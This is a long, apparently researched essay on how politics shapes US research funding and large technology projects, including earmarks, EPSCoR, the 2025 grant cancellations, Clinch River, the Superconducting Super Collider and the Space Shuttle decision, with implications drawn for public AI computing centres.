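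Earmarks plausibly lead to more articles with fewer citations each, but the estimated sizes of these effects deserve little trust. A simple regression gives about 2 to 3 extra articles per $1 million in earmarks, while Payne's preferred instrumental-variables estimates give between 21 and 41. Payne treats earmarks as a lasting stock of capital, so the extra articles would appear every year, a remarkable return on a single payment. By comparison, Payne and Siow estimate that $1 million of federal research funding of all kinds produces 10 more articles, with almost no change in citations per article. When Payne treated each earmark as affecting only one year's research, the results from one of the two sources of earmark data reversed, showing fewer articles and more citations per article.

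### EPSCoR, a competition reserved for some states

Congress can also spread research money across states without choosing the recipients. The Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research, or EPSCoR, is an NSF programme for states that win little of the agency's research money. Researchers in those states still submit proposals for review, but they don't compete with applicants from states such as California or Massachusetts. Several other agencies have similar programmes.

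Evidence on the results of set-aside programmes is thin. In *The Effect of Earmarking and Set-Aside Programs on Research Funding and Productivity*, Payne found that universities eligible for these programmes published fewer but higher-quality papers, while earmarks were associated with more papers of lower quality. This suggests that reviewers matter even when a law narrows the field of applicants. However, the distribution of research money across universities, which the programmes are meant to change, shifted only modestly.

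*EPSCoR a comparative longitudinal study of research and scholarly outputs*, published by a foundation that promotes the programme, found that eligible states did better than others on many measures of output per $1 million of federal research money, though not on patents. They produced less per person. Additional federal money might not produce as much per dollar in these states, because a state with little money may fund only its best projects, and state governments pay for many of the professors whose papers the study counted.

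### Why causation is hard to show

Legislators often seek committees that matter to their districts, so a farming district with a seat on the agriculture committee would probably receive farm money whoever held the seat. In *The Political Economy of Federal Assistance*, Lenard (2010) found that local need, income and unemployment helped predict new federal awards in 2008. Lenard therefore doubts that members of powerful committees can steer awards as they like.

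Strong institutions cause a similar problem. A leading university wins grants on merit, employs many voters and can afford a government relations office, so grants and political support would be correlated even if the support had no effect. Comparing an institution with itself over time removes the influence of its permanent strengths. In Hegde's data, the effect of a subcommittee seat appears only after this adjustment, which implies that the represented institutions would otherwise have received less than similar ones elsewhere. The adjustment fails if an institution is improving and its state gains a seat for the same reason. Studying subcommittee members who leave through death or retirement helps avoid this problem.

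To isolate the effect of federal funding on research, Payne and Siow predicted each university's funding from the number of its alumni on the appropriations committees. Recent earmark requests suggest that this link is real. Aguilar-Smith and McCambly found that 24 senators requested about $636 million for fiscal 2026 for projects at universities they had attended, with Republicans requesting nearly three quarters of that amount. But Payne and Siow's method is valid only if alumni on the committees affect research solely through federal funding, and a university that produces senators may also attract donors and good researchers.

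National totals are even harder to explain, because control of government rarely changes. *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States* (Furnas, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) covers 171 federal science and research accounts from fiscal 1980 to 2020. Congress enacted about $150 million more per account when Republicans controlled the House, and about $100 million more under Republican presidents. With more controls for the economy and the budget, the differences were similar in size but no longer statistically significant. Republicans held the House for 20 of those 41 budgets, all after 1994, so other changes in the mid-1990s could explain part of the difference.

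### Grant cancellations in 2025 and 2026

Statistical studies usually have to infer motives from spending patterns, but in one recent case the government stated its motive. In October 2025 the Department of Energy cancelled about $7.5 billion in clean energy grants in states that had voted for Kamala Harris. The New Republic's *Trump Team Admits He's Been Defunding States That Didn't Vote for Him* reports that government lawyers later acknowledged in court papers that officials had chosen which grants to cancel "based solely" on political criteria.

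In January 2026, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that the Energy Department's grant cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The remedy was small, requiring the department to restore nearly $28 million, according to King (2026), in *Judge rejects Trump DOE grant cancellations in blue states*. Mehta also declined to hold that "the mere presence of political considerations" makes an agency's action unconstitutional, according to a passage quoted in NOTUS's *Federal Judge Rules Trump's Energy Project Cuts Are Unlawful*.

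In the first month of NIH funding cuts in 2025, about 40 percent of the affected organisations were in states that Trump had won, according to KFF Health News' *Beyond Ivy League, RFK Jr.'s NIH Slashed Science Funding Across States*. To tell whether these states or the others lost more than their share, one would also need to know how much NIH money each group had before the cuts.

Final losses can also mislead about motives. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cancelled nearly 700 public health grants, Republican-led and Democratic-led states lost about equally at first. Nearly two dozen Democratic-led states then sued, and courts blocked many of the cuts. Democratic-led states recovered nearly 80 percent of their grants, while Republican-led states recovered less than 5 percent, according to KFF Health News' *Blue States That Sued Kept Most CDC Grants*. The difference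 came from who went to court, but the final figures alone could suggest that a Republican administration had targeted Republican-led states.

### What to expect for AI research money

The older studies suggest that politics affects where a few percent of merit-reviewed AI grant money goes. If NSF awarded $1 billion in AI grants and committee influence had the same effect as Hegde found at NIH, about $46 million would go to different institutions. A university that would otherwise receive $10 million would get about $590,000 more for each additional subcommittee member from its state. The comparison is loose, because NIH has many institutes and diseases for legislators to favour. But a committee report could have a similar effect on AI grants by urging work on farming or mining, if a university in a member's home state specialises in that field.

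The effect could now be larger. All the NIH grants in Hegde's study predate August 2025, when President Trump ordered senior officials not to "routinely defer" to peer reviewers and gave political appointees the power to cancel grants that do not fit agency priorities. KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power* describes the order, which covers grants across the government. With fewer limits on appointees, a president has less need to influence grants through the choice of research fields.

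There is much less evidence on contracts for building and running large computers. According to Furnas and colleagues, in 2019 the government had $370 billion in outstanding obligations for grants and similar awards from its science and research accounts, but more than $1.5 trillion for contractors. If the wartime contracts are a guide, places that already have the electricity, buildings and staff should have a large advantage whatever their politics.

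Averages are also of little help in predicting where a single machine will go. A political advantage of 5 percent could mean that every award is slightly larger than it should be, or that one award in twenty goes to the wrong place. The difference may hardly matter for a programme with hundreds of grants, but for one supercomputer it could mean either a slightly inflated budget or a badly chosen site, and only from the records of that decision could anyone tell which had happened.

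## Why large technology projects are started early and stopped late

Governments build so few very large technology projects that economists have had to study them individually. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines six US programmes meant to produce commercially useful technology: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, the breeder reactor, photovoltaics (solar cells) and synthetic fuels. Its central claim is that political institutions introduce "predictable systematic biases" into such programmes, so that they tend to cost more and achieve less than planned (quoted in Nemet, 2023, *Publicly funded demonstrations*).

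An early experiment is valuable mainly because it shows whether to spend more. Suppose a full-size demonstration plant costs $1 billion and the technology has a one-in-four chance of working. The plant would be worth $3 billion if the technology works and nothing otherwise. Building it straight away loses $250 million on average. If the government first spends $50 million on laboratory tests that settle the question, and builds only after a good result, it gains $450 million on average. If it builds whatever the tests show, it loses $300 million on average, including the $50 million spent on tests.

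Testing a technology employs a few specialists and gives members of Congress little to claim credit for, while building it employs thousands of people and needs suppliers in many districts. Political support is therefore weak during testing, when the government should be learning, and strongest during construction, when it may need to stop the project.

A programme usually begins in response to a problem in the news, such as an energy shortage or a foreign rival. Politicians want visible results before interest fades, so the agency moves to a large demonstration before the small-scale research is finished. When the project runs into trouble, contractors and the members of Congress who represent their workers resist cancellation. Officials may also conceal the trouble. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), found in *Opportunity to Improve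 Management of Major System Acquisitions* (1996) that Department of Energy managers saw themselves as advocates for their projects, which gave them a reason to hide problems that might lead to cancellation.

The easiest way to cover the overruns is to take money from smaller research in the same budget. Cohen told the journalist Anne Michaud that scientists learn from this that small projects don't last, so they propose one big enough to be hard to cancel.

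### Verdicts on the six programmes

Only communications satellites clearly paid for themselves, and the government's investment in them helped create a multibillion-dollar industry. Cohen also considered photovoltaics a technical success, although there was no large solar industry at the time. One has since developed, so an assessment of a project can depend heavily on when it is made.

Cohen counted the other four programmes as failures: the airliner, the Shuttle, the breeder and synthetic fuels. Cohen's criticism was that the government learned these programmes probably wouldn't work and failed to rearrange them, not that they were commercially disappointing. This standard seems fair, since a programme that tests a bad idea cheaply and then stops has been useful.

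The American supersonic airliner had a typically rushed start. Britain and France were already developing Concorde when Pan American took options on six of them. Within days of receiving a review committee's report in June 1963, President Kennedy announced an American competitor, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019). Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Cohen and Noll were harshest about synthetic fuels, on which the government wasted about $3 billion. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, a think tank opposed to such programmes, they wrote that the effort "had a quality of madness to it" and that official studies had estimated its costs would exceed its benefits by billions of dollars. Cohen also objected that NASA took money from space science to cover the Shuttle's overruns.

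### The Clinch River breeder reactor

A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction, and a breeder turns some of the rest into plutonium, which can. This is useful if uranium is scarce. But the usual design is cooled by liquid sodium, which burns or explodes on contact with water, and plutonium can fuel bombs as well as reactors.

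The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US nuclear programme, expected electricity use to keep growing fast and cheap uranium to run out. In 1974 it was still forecasting about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, according to *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009). The actual figure was about 100. The forecast capacity would have supplied four times as much electricity as the whole country used in 2008. The AEC also assumed that within 15 years breeder reactors would cost no more to build than ordinary ones. A 1977 revision assumed they would always cost 25 to 75 percent more.

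President Nixon made the breeder reactor the top priority of his energy programme in June 1971, soon after losing the supersonic airliner project. *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) describes a White House meeting at which Nixon asked the AEC's chairman whether the reactor would be another supersonic airliner. The chairman said it would not, and Nixon said they would go ahead anyway. Sokolski later worked in the Senate to kill the project, but his account of the meeting comes from David Freeman, a Nixon adviser who was there. Freeman believed that Nixon already doubted the reactor's commercial prospects.

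Cohen told Michaud that by 1975 it was clear that the assumptions behind the breeder no longer held. Electricity demand was growing more slowly because prices had risen, and utilities were cancelling reactors. But this was probably less clear at the time than Cohen suggests. England (1982) explains in *The Clinch River Folly* that uranium prices rose in the mid-1970s, which seemed to strengthen the case for breeders until prospectors, drawn by the higher prices, found huge new deposits in Canada and Australia. By 1982 there was little doubt. Official forecasts of nuclear capacity in 2000 had fallen from a high of 1,500 gigawatts to 105, and American uranium mines were closing for lack of buyers.

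The reactor also faced a security objection, because in 1974 India had exploded a nuclear device using plutonium it had separated with American help. President Carter suspended the reactor's licensing in 1977, but Congress kept funding it. In a statement held by The American Presidency Project, Carter complained that the government was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on a reactor it didn't need. Since construction could not start, the project ordered major components and stored them in warehouses.

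The estimated cost of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor rose from $400 million in 1971 to $699 million in 1972, $1.7 billion in 1974 and $3.6 billion by late 1982. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) found that even the $3.6 billion estimate left out the plutonium fuel.

Electric utilities had promised $257 million for the Clinch River breeder reactor, or 64 percent of the 1971 estimate. Their contract made the government pay almost all cost increases, so by 1982 the pledge covered only 7 percent. The utilities therefore had even less reason to object to overruns than a district does in the common-pool model. In 1977 the House rejected, by 206 votes to 196, an amendment that would have made industry pay half of any overrun above $2.5 billion, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II*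 (1977). The League, an environmental group, opposed the reactor.

The reactor would be built in Tennessee, but subcontracts went all over the country, and Cohen thought this was much of the project's appeal in Congress. Plans for a larger follow-on plant are more direct evidence that work was spread deliberately. According to England, the Department of Energy divided its $15 million request so that every nuclear architect-engineering firm in the country could get about the same amount of work. Sokolski claims that most House members had received public works in return for supporting the breeder. That is hard to accept without a list of the projects, especially since the House voted against further funding in December 1982.

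Nader's *Technological Dinosaur* quotes a 1973 memorandum in which Burns and Roe, an engineering firm on the project, said it was "already clear" that the results would be "extremely poor". Yet the design work went on for another decade. To pay for it, the department took money from research on breeder fuels, which might have helped whichever design succeeded. At Hanford, in Washington State, the government spent $234 million on a plant to make and examine breeder fuel, but ended up using the plant for storage and offices.

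Howard Baker, a Republican senator from Tennessee, became majority leader in 1981 and protected the reactor through several close votes. An attempt to end it failed by two votes in 1981, and another failed by one vote in September 1982. That December the Senate voted 49 to 48 to keep some money for it, according to LCV's *1982 Scorecard Vote* (1982). Baker's influence may well have decided votes this close, but it cannot explain why Congress was already funding the project against a president's wishes in the late 1970s, when his party was in the minority.

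A revolt by conservatives finally beat Baker. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that disliked Baker but had supported the reactor, changed sides after Sokolski asked its research director why it was backing an enormous public works project in Baker's state. Taxpayer groups joined environmentalists in opposing the reactor. When the government proposed a new cost-sharing plan to attract private investors, the Congressional Budget Office calculated that it would cost taxpayers almost $250 million more than simply paying for the reactor, according to Nader's *That Clinches It*. On October 26, 1983, the Senate voted 56 to 40 to end the funding, after the project had spent about $1.7 billion.

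### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, smashing protons together in a circular tunnel more than 50 miles around. It was intended for basic physics research and had no commercial forecast that could prove wrong. President Reagan endorsed it in January 1987, and the Department of Energy estimated its cost that year at $5.3 billion.

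Twenty-five states competed to host the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), according to Westfall's *The Site Contest for Fermilab* (1989). The benefits to the winner included 5,000 to 8,000 jobs. In November 1988, two days after George Bush of Texas won the presidential election, the Department of Energy chose Waxahachie, a small town near Dallas. Senator Alan Dixon of Illinois said politics had decided the choice, and Northern Star's *Illinois victimized by politics in atom smasher site choice* (1988) repeated the charge. But Kevles notes in *Good-bye to the SSC* that a National Academy of Sciences committee had rated the Texas site outstanding on every major criterion, and that only Texas had offered $1 billion towards the cost.

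Politics may have done more damage by requiring states to compete for the Superconducting Super Collider. Illinois already had Fermilab, the country's leading accelerator laboratory. Riordan (2016), a historian of the project, and two co-authors estimate that building at a new site added about $2 billion to the cost, though official estimates ranged from about $0.5 billion to $1 billion. Riordan also thinks no government could have given Fermilab so large a project without letting other states compete.

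Support for a single-site project should fall once the losers know they have lost, and the House did turn against the collider.

| Vote | For the collider | Against |
|---|---|---|
| House, 1989 | 331 | 92 |
| House, June 1992 | 181 | 232 |
| House, June 1993 | 150 | 280 |
| Senate, September 1993 | 57 | 42 |
| House, October 1993 | 143 | 282 |

*Reversal of Fortune* (Basuchoudhary, Pecorino and Shughart, 1999) tested this explanation and found that representatives from states that had competed for the collider and lost were significantly more likely than others to switch from supporting it to opposing it. But the House approved construction by 331 to 92 in 1989, after Texas had won, so later events probably also contributed to the switch.

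Several factors contributed to the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993. Its estimated cost had roughly doubled, the Soviet Union was gone, and voters wanted a smaller deficit. The government had counted on $1.7 billion from other countries and received hardly any of it. Prominent physicists in other fields testified that the collider would take money from cheaper and more useful research. Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, its main defender, blamed newly elected House members, 81 of whom voted against it in October, out of 113. But Kevles points out that returning members also opposed it, by 200 to 111.

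Senator Johnston's own history fits the theory well. He opposed the collider until General Dynamics committed to making magnets for it at a factory in Louisiana. He chaired both Senate panels that controlled the project and twice helped save it there. The collider's supporters also pointed to 20,000 contracts across most states, but the vast majority of the large procurement contracts went to only five states, with Texas receiving the most.

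The space station had many of the same problems as the collider. In the same week of June 1993, the House rejected the collider by 130 votes and kept the station by one. The American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993) attributes the difference to the station's larger and more widely distributed workforce. The station also had substantial foreign partners, so jobs may not be the whole reason.

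In October the House instructed its negotiators to cancel the collider, and the Senate's negotiators gave in. About $2 billion had gone into the project, including money from Texas, and contractors had dug some 14 miles of tunnel. Congress used the $640 million intended for the next year's work to shut the project down.

### How well the theory holds up

Both projects ended, as did the supersonic airliner and the synthetic fuels programme, which fits poorly with a theory that such projects are hard to stop. Of the four failures, only the Shuttle was still running when the book appeared. The Energy Department's wider record is similar. GAO counted 80 major projects between 1980 and 1996, of which the department completed 15 and terminated 31, with the rest still under way. Two thirds of the projects that had ended were therefore cancelled.

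The theory fits the evidence better if it claims that projects are stopped late, not that they are never stopped. The 31 cancelled projects had cost more than $10 billion, and Clinch River lasted eight years after Cohen thought the evidence against it was clear. But this version is harder to test, because someone has to decide when the evidence turned against a project, and hindsight makes it easy to choose too early a date. Some projects on GAO's list were also reasonable when they started, and circumstances later changed. The department spent $2.8 billion on a uranium enrichment plant in Ohio and gave it up when demand for nuclear fuel fell.

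GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), presented to Congress in April, predicted that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose and foreign money did not arrive. That prediction failed when the House voted to kill the collider two months later. Money already spent evidently protects a project less than money still to come, and the protection is weaker still when most of the money will go to a few states. Clinch River suggests something similar, since its contracts kept it going for years before it had a building.

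Many overruns have causes other than pork. One is that first-of-a-kind machines are hard to price. In *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes 1993), a GAO director explained how the collider's estimate had grown from $8.25 billion. The Department of Energy had left out $1.2 billion of costs that it expected other sources to cover, and President Clinton's plan to stretch construction over three more years added at least $1.6 billion. Earlier, physicists had found that the original design might not produce enough collisions, and fixing that cost roughly another $2 billion. In Europe, the Large Hadron Collider's budget rose from 2.8 billion to 4.3 billion Swiss francs, although its laboratory did not face an annual vote in Congress.

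Still, Rezendes found the kind of concealment the theory predicts. In July 1991 the main contractor awarded magnet contracts worth $117 million more than the budget allowed, and it did not begin formally recording the excess until April 1993. It said it expected later savings to make up the difference.

Six cases are too few to show how often any of this happens, and the book's examples may be unusually bad. *Across the “Second Valley of Death”* (Hart, 2017) examined energy demonstrations under President Obama. According to the summary in ITIF's *U.S. May Need New Agency to Bridge Gap Between Clean Energy R&D* (2017), it concluded that the pork barrel pattern "is not inevitable" but remains a real danger for large projects. Refusing to fund demonstrations would also have drawbacks. *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support* (Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus, 2018) describes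 the dilemma: private investors have weak incentives to pay for large demonstrations, and governments have a poor record of running them.

### Where AI computing fits the pattern

Public AI computing projects could be rushed from the start. AI computing is prominent in the news, and politicians can present it as a race with a foreign rival, as they did with Concorde and with European physics. They can also hold a public opening for a large machine. If Congress pays for the machine within a fixed research budget, any overrun would have to come out of grants or smaller machines, which should worry researchers most. A private partner whose contribution is capped would also have little reason to object to rising costs.

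A public AI computing centre carries less technical risk than the Clinch River reactor did, because an agency can buy processors that already work and test them on real research before ordering thousands more. The centre's operators can see within months how many people want to use it and for what, whereas Clinch River's designers had to wait years to learn whether their reactor would be useful. Because people can use the centre remotely, it may also have supporters in many more districts than a reactor does.

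AI centres differ from the Super Collider mainly in that their hardware ages within a few years. The Super Collider would have been about as useful in 2003 as in 1999, so a delay mainly raised its cost. But if a government buys processors with a useful life of five years, and they sit in crates for two years because the building has no electricity, it loses 40 percent of that life. Delaying the order would waste much less, because the same money will probably buy better processors later. Stretching out the construction of an AI centre to fit an annual budget could therefore waste most of the machine's value without raising its official price.

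The government also gets a regular chance to stop as machines age, because an old machine becomes uncompetitive unless someone pays to replace it. One bad purchase is therefore unlikely to last as long as Clinch River did. But the building, power supply and staff last much longer than the processors. An institution that already has them can offer to house the next machine for less than a newcomer could, and will have employees, suppliers and a member of Congress ready to argue for it.

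## How jobs and contractors shaped the Space Shuttle decision

The Space Shuttle, which Cohen counted among the four failures, flew from 1981 to 2011. Its winged orbiter carried the crew and cargo, launched attached to a large fuel tank with a booster on either side, and glided back to a runway. President Nixon approved the programme on January 5, 1972, ten months before he stood for re-election.

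T. A. Heppenheimer and John Logsdon, two historians who studied the decision in detail, both conclude that aerospace jobs influenced Nixon, but they disagree about whether the promise of cheap spaceflight did. Heppenheimer wrote his history, *The Space Shuttle Decision*, for NASA, and it is available from the National Space Society. Logsdon interviewed many of the participants and later studied the archives of Nixon's White House.

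### From a $12 billion Shuttle to a $5.5 billion one

NASA first wanted a vehicle whose booster and orbiter were both reusable, which would have cost $10 billion to $12 billion to develop. In May 1971 the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), proposed limiting NASA's total budget to $3.2 billion a year. George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, responded with a plan that gave the Shuttle at most $1 billion a year. According to Heppenheimer, that was enough to build an orbiter but not a booster. By autumn NASA had a cheaper design, at about $6 billion.

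On December 2, OMB sent Nixon a memorandum setting out the alternatives, which ranged from the $12 billion vehicle, at $5 million per launch, to a $3 billion glider on a throwaway rocket, at $30 million per launch. The more expensive vehicle would cost $9 billion more to develop and save $25 million per launch, so it would need 360 launches to recover the difference, even ignoring interest.

OMB recommended a small Shuttle for $4 billion to $5 billion. It could carry about 80 percent of the payloads planned for the larger designs, and the existing Titan III rocket would launch the biggest satellites. OMB also warned that NASA's estimates might be about 50 percent too low.

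Nixon accepted OMB's version. James Fletcher, NASA's administrator, kept bargaining, and on December 29 he sent OMB five options with NASA's own cost estimates.

| Payload bay (feet) | Payload (pounds) | Development ($ billion) | Cost per flight ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 30 (OMB's version) | 30,000 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 12 × 40 | 30,000 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| 14 × 45 (Fletcher's offer) | 45,000 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
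| 14 × 50 | 65,000 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 15 × 60 (NASA's first choice) | 65,000 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

On these figures, the largest Shuttle cost only 17 percent more to develop than the smallest, and it had more than four times the cargo space. At a meeting on January 3, OMB director George Shultz overruled his own staff and chose the largest. A NASA official later recalled Shultz saying, "If we're going to do it, let's do it right."

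OMB's analysts had not changed their minds. A few days earlier, one of them, John Sullivan, had argued again that continuing to use the Titan III would be cheapest. But he calculated that this would save only $100 million compared with a small Shuttle with Titan boosters, which was much smaller than the uncertainty in everyone's estimates.

### Jobs and the 1972 election

The most direct evidence of job politics is Fletcher's letter of November 22, 1971 to Jonathan Rose, a White House aide who was tracking aerospace unemployment. Fletcher told Rose that an early start on the Shuttle would create 8,800 direct jobs by the end of 1972 and 24,000 by the end of 1973.

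John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy chief, told Logsdon in 1983 that jobs had been "a very important consideration in Nixon's mind". He said that White House staff compared unemployment figures with a list of battleground states, and that this gave the space programme "an importance out of proportion to its budget".

California mattered most because it had 45 electoral votes in 1972, more than any other state, and a large aerospace industry that was losing work as the Apollo moon programme ended. Logsdon's book, discussed in The Space Review's *After Apollo*, lists the wish to employ Californian aerospace workers as one of three reasons for the decision. Seminar notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make the stronger claim that the industry's decline in California, Texas and Florida "forced the President to approve something for NASA".

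White House plans for the announcement support the same conclusion. In November, Peter Flanigan, the aide Rose reported to, still expected Nixon to approve only the $3 billion glider. He wanted most of the coverage to be in the aerospace trade press, which would reassure the industry without attracting critics.

Nixon's staff had also looked for other ways to employ the industry. In the second half of 1971 they collected proposals for civilian technology, including high-speed rail and a two-way television network. By Christmas they had rejected all of them. Heppenheimer thinks this freed money for a larger Shuttle, though an official who attended the meetings said nobody had discussed the two programmes as alternatives.

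The jobs were badly timed for an election in November 1972. Fletcher's first jobs figure was for the end of December, and NASA did not choose a firm to build the orbiter until late July. Few voters could have held a Shuttle job by election day, so any political benefit would have come mainly from the announcement. Ehrlichman was also speaking more than eleven years later, and Fletcher's letter shows only what NASA thought would persuade the White House.

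Even so, this is better evidence of motive than most research on presidential particularism has. It also fits Kriner and Reeves's finding that swing states do especially well when a president is seeking re-election. *Was the Space Shuttle a Mistake?* (Althouse, 2011) quotes an article in which Logsdon lists both contractor jobs and the 1972 election among the important factors in the decision.

But jobs explain Nixon's decision to approve a Shuttle much better than his choice of design. OMB's small Shuttle would also have employed aerospace workers, and Nixon had been content with it in December.

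Congress had a smaller part in the decision. Democrats controlled both chambers, and several prominent Democratic senators attacked the Shuttle, but Congress still funded it. In *Dick Nixon's Space Program*, Spudis objects to singling Nixon out for pork-barrel politics, since politics had already influenced where NASA put its Houston centre.

Legislators fought over the Shuttle's launch site. About 20 states proposed more than a hundred locations. The strongest rival to Cape Canaveral was White Sands in New Mexico, which had high ground, dry weather and the support of Clinton Anderson, the New Mexico senator who chaired the Senate space committee. But Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, threatened to oppose all money for the Shuttle unless NASA made full use of its existing facilities.

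NASA chose Cape Canaveral, where it could convert the Apollo buildings and launch pads for $150 million. At about the same time, Anderson lost a nuclear rocket programme that had a research centre in his state. Congress had appropriated $69 million for the programme, but Nixon released only $29 million. A committee chair's support was evidently not enough against a cheaper site and an unwilling president.

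### The contractors and the boosters

In January 1972 NASA still had to choose the Shuttle's boosters. Solid boosters burn fuel packed into a casing. Of the liquid alternatives, a pump-fed booster used pumps to move fuel to the engine, while a pressure-fed one used pressure in the tanks, which allowed simpler engines but required heavier tanks.

Four contractors gave their recommendations in February. Low wrote that these were the ones "most predictable based on vested interests".

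Boeing, which had built the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket, recommended a pump-fed version of that stage and urged NASA to eliminate solids. Lockheed made large solid motors and recommended solids. The other two firms fit Low's remark less well. McDonnell Douglas had long built liquid-fuelled rockets but preferred solids, which it also used as extra boosters on its Delta rocket. North American Rockwell thought either type could be right, depending on which costs mattered most to NASA.

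Self-interest is a likely explanation for Boeing's and Lockheed's advice. But engineers also tend to trust the technology they know and can estimate its cost more reliably, so the advice could have been sincere.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama also had a stake in the choice of booster. Marshall specialised in liquid-fuelled rockets, and its director, Eberhard Rees, hoped for a liquid booster because it would bring the centre more work. Daniel Taft, who handled NASA's budget at OMB, pointed out that Marshall had "much to lose" from solid boosters yet was managing the studies of them. The studies were small, with NASA giving four manufacturers $150,000 each and one month. Taft expected NASA, if left alone, to choose the pressure-fed liquid booster.

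By March, the expected cost of the orbiter had risen about $600 million in ten weeks. Sullivan passed NASA's new estimates to his superiors.

| Estimates in March 1972 | Pressure-fed | Pump-fed | Solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster development ($ million) | 1,400 | 1,080 | 350 |
| Total development ($ million) | 6,210 | 5,880 | 5,150 |
| Cost per flight ($ million) | 9.3 | 8.6 | 10.4 |

Shultz had told NASA to stay within $5.5 billion, and only the solid boosters met that limit. They cost $730 million less to develop than pump-fed boosters but $1.8 million more per flight, so the pump-fed design would have been cheaper overall only after more than 400 flights. The pressure-fed design would have needed more than 950 flights to be cheaper than the solid boosters.

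NASA chose solid-fuel boosters, against Marshall's wishes and NASA's own earlier preference. This is the clearest case in the decision of a budget limit outweighing an organisation's interest in getting work. But Marshall did not lose much, because it would manage the development of the solid boosters as well as the main engine and the fuel tank. If NASA had planned to give the boosters to someone else, Marshall might have resisted harder.

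McDonnell Douglas warned about solid rocket motors in its report, after reviewing 2,128 firings and finding 13 relevant failures. The crew could probably escape in most cases, but might not have time if hot gas burned through the casing next to the fuel tank. In January 1986, gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and the crew of seven died. The pressure to choose solid motors had come from OMB's limit on development costs, and neither jobs nor Marshall's interests can explain it.

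### North American Rockwell and Thiokol

Four firms bid to build the orbiter, and in late July 1972 NASA awarded the $2.6 billion contract to North American Rockwell of California. Five of the company's directors had donated to Nixon's 1968 campaign, most of them about $1,000. Jean Westwood, who chaired the Democratic National Committee, pointed to the donations and accused Nixon of using taxpayers' money for his re-election.

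Heppenheimer identifies a more serious conflict of interest. Dale Myers, the NASA official who picked the evaluation board's members, had spent his career at North American. Low wrote that Myers had given up all his connections with the company. Fletcher, Low and a third official made the final choice without Myers.

NASA had a reasonable case for choosing North American. Grumman had the best technical score, but North American had the highest overall score and the lowest cost. NASA also objected that Grumman planned to hire too quickly, which could commit it to a design too early, and liked that North American proposed the fewest person-years of labour. Officials trying to create as many jobs as possible before the November election would have favoured Grumman's fast hiring and disliked North American's low labour estimate.

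In his private notes, Low called the White House's lack of interest in the award "remarkable". Fletcher had told him that he had no commitment even to keep the White House informed. The winner's location in California is little evidence that Nixon interfered. Lockheed was also based there and part of McDonnell Douglas's proposal came from Huntington Beach, so Nixon could expect the state to do well without his interference.

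Several of the losing firms still got work. In 1973 North American hired Grumman to build the orbiter's wing and McDonnell Douglas to build the small rockets for manoeuvring in orbit, while NASA chose Martin Marietta to build the fuel tank. Sharing the work gave more firms a reason to defend the programme, but Heppenheimer cites no evidence that anyone divided the work to win votes, and the firms also had engineers with relevant experience.

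The contract for the solid motors attracted the most lasting suspicion. In 1973 NASA chose Thiokol, which had its plant in Utah, over Aerojet, Lockheed and a division of United Technologies. Lockheed protested to the General Accounting Office (GAO). *Bid Protest Lockheed Space Shuttle Solid Rocket Motors*, by Stephens, Wartow and Kloman, reports that GAO's auditors found Thiokol's proposal cheaper than Lockheed's, but by substantially less than the $122 million NASA had estimated. GAO suggested that NASA reconsider. NASA kept its choice and signed with Thiokol in June 1974, according to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1988).

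Fletcher had been president of the University of Utah before he came to NASA. When the White House considered him for a second term as administrator after the Challenger accident, supporters of a rival candidate brought up his Utah background and the Thiokol award, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

Fletcher's position in 1973 and NASA's overestimate of Thiokol's cost advantage are documented, but it is only a suspicion that he favoured Thiokol. GAO's *NASA Procurement* (1987) re-examined the award, found no evidence that NASA staff had broken conflict-of-interest rules, and concluded that NASA had responded properly to the earlier protest decision. Such a review can't rule out a quiet preference. But Thiokol was cheaper than Lockheed even by the auditors' assessment, and Fletcher's old business ties were to Aerojet, a losing bidder. A company he had co-founded merged with Aerojet's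 spacecraft division in 1961, according to the Los Angeles Times' *J. C. Fletcher; Headed NASA Before, After Space Disaster*.

Electoral politics doesn't explain the choice of Thiokol either. Thiokol built its motors in Utah, which had four electoral votes, while Aerojet planned to build its motors in Florida, which had more. Aerojet's motor had no joints between segments. NASA recognised the advantages of this design but rejected it because Thiokol's was cheaper, according to a 1973 document described in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Rejected Seamless Rocket to Save Money*.

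GAO (1986) found that Thiokol had been the only supplier since it won the award. By the time of the Challenger accident, Thiokol's NASA work was bringing in an estimated $300 million to $400 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*.

### Astronauts, prestige, satellites and savings

The other two reasons in Logsdon's account are the wish to keep Americans flying in space and the Shuttle's possible military uses.

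The first was probably at least as important as jobs. In October 1970 Low had argued that the Shuttle would allow human spaceflight to continue "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal". *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon, 2014) calls this the winning argument, since it spared Nixon from choosing a destination. NASA had also left itself few alternatives. *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (Callahan, 2014) reports that the agency gave up the Saturn V and cancelled two Apollo flights to free money for later programmes, including the Shuttle.

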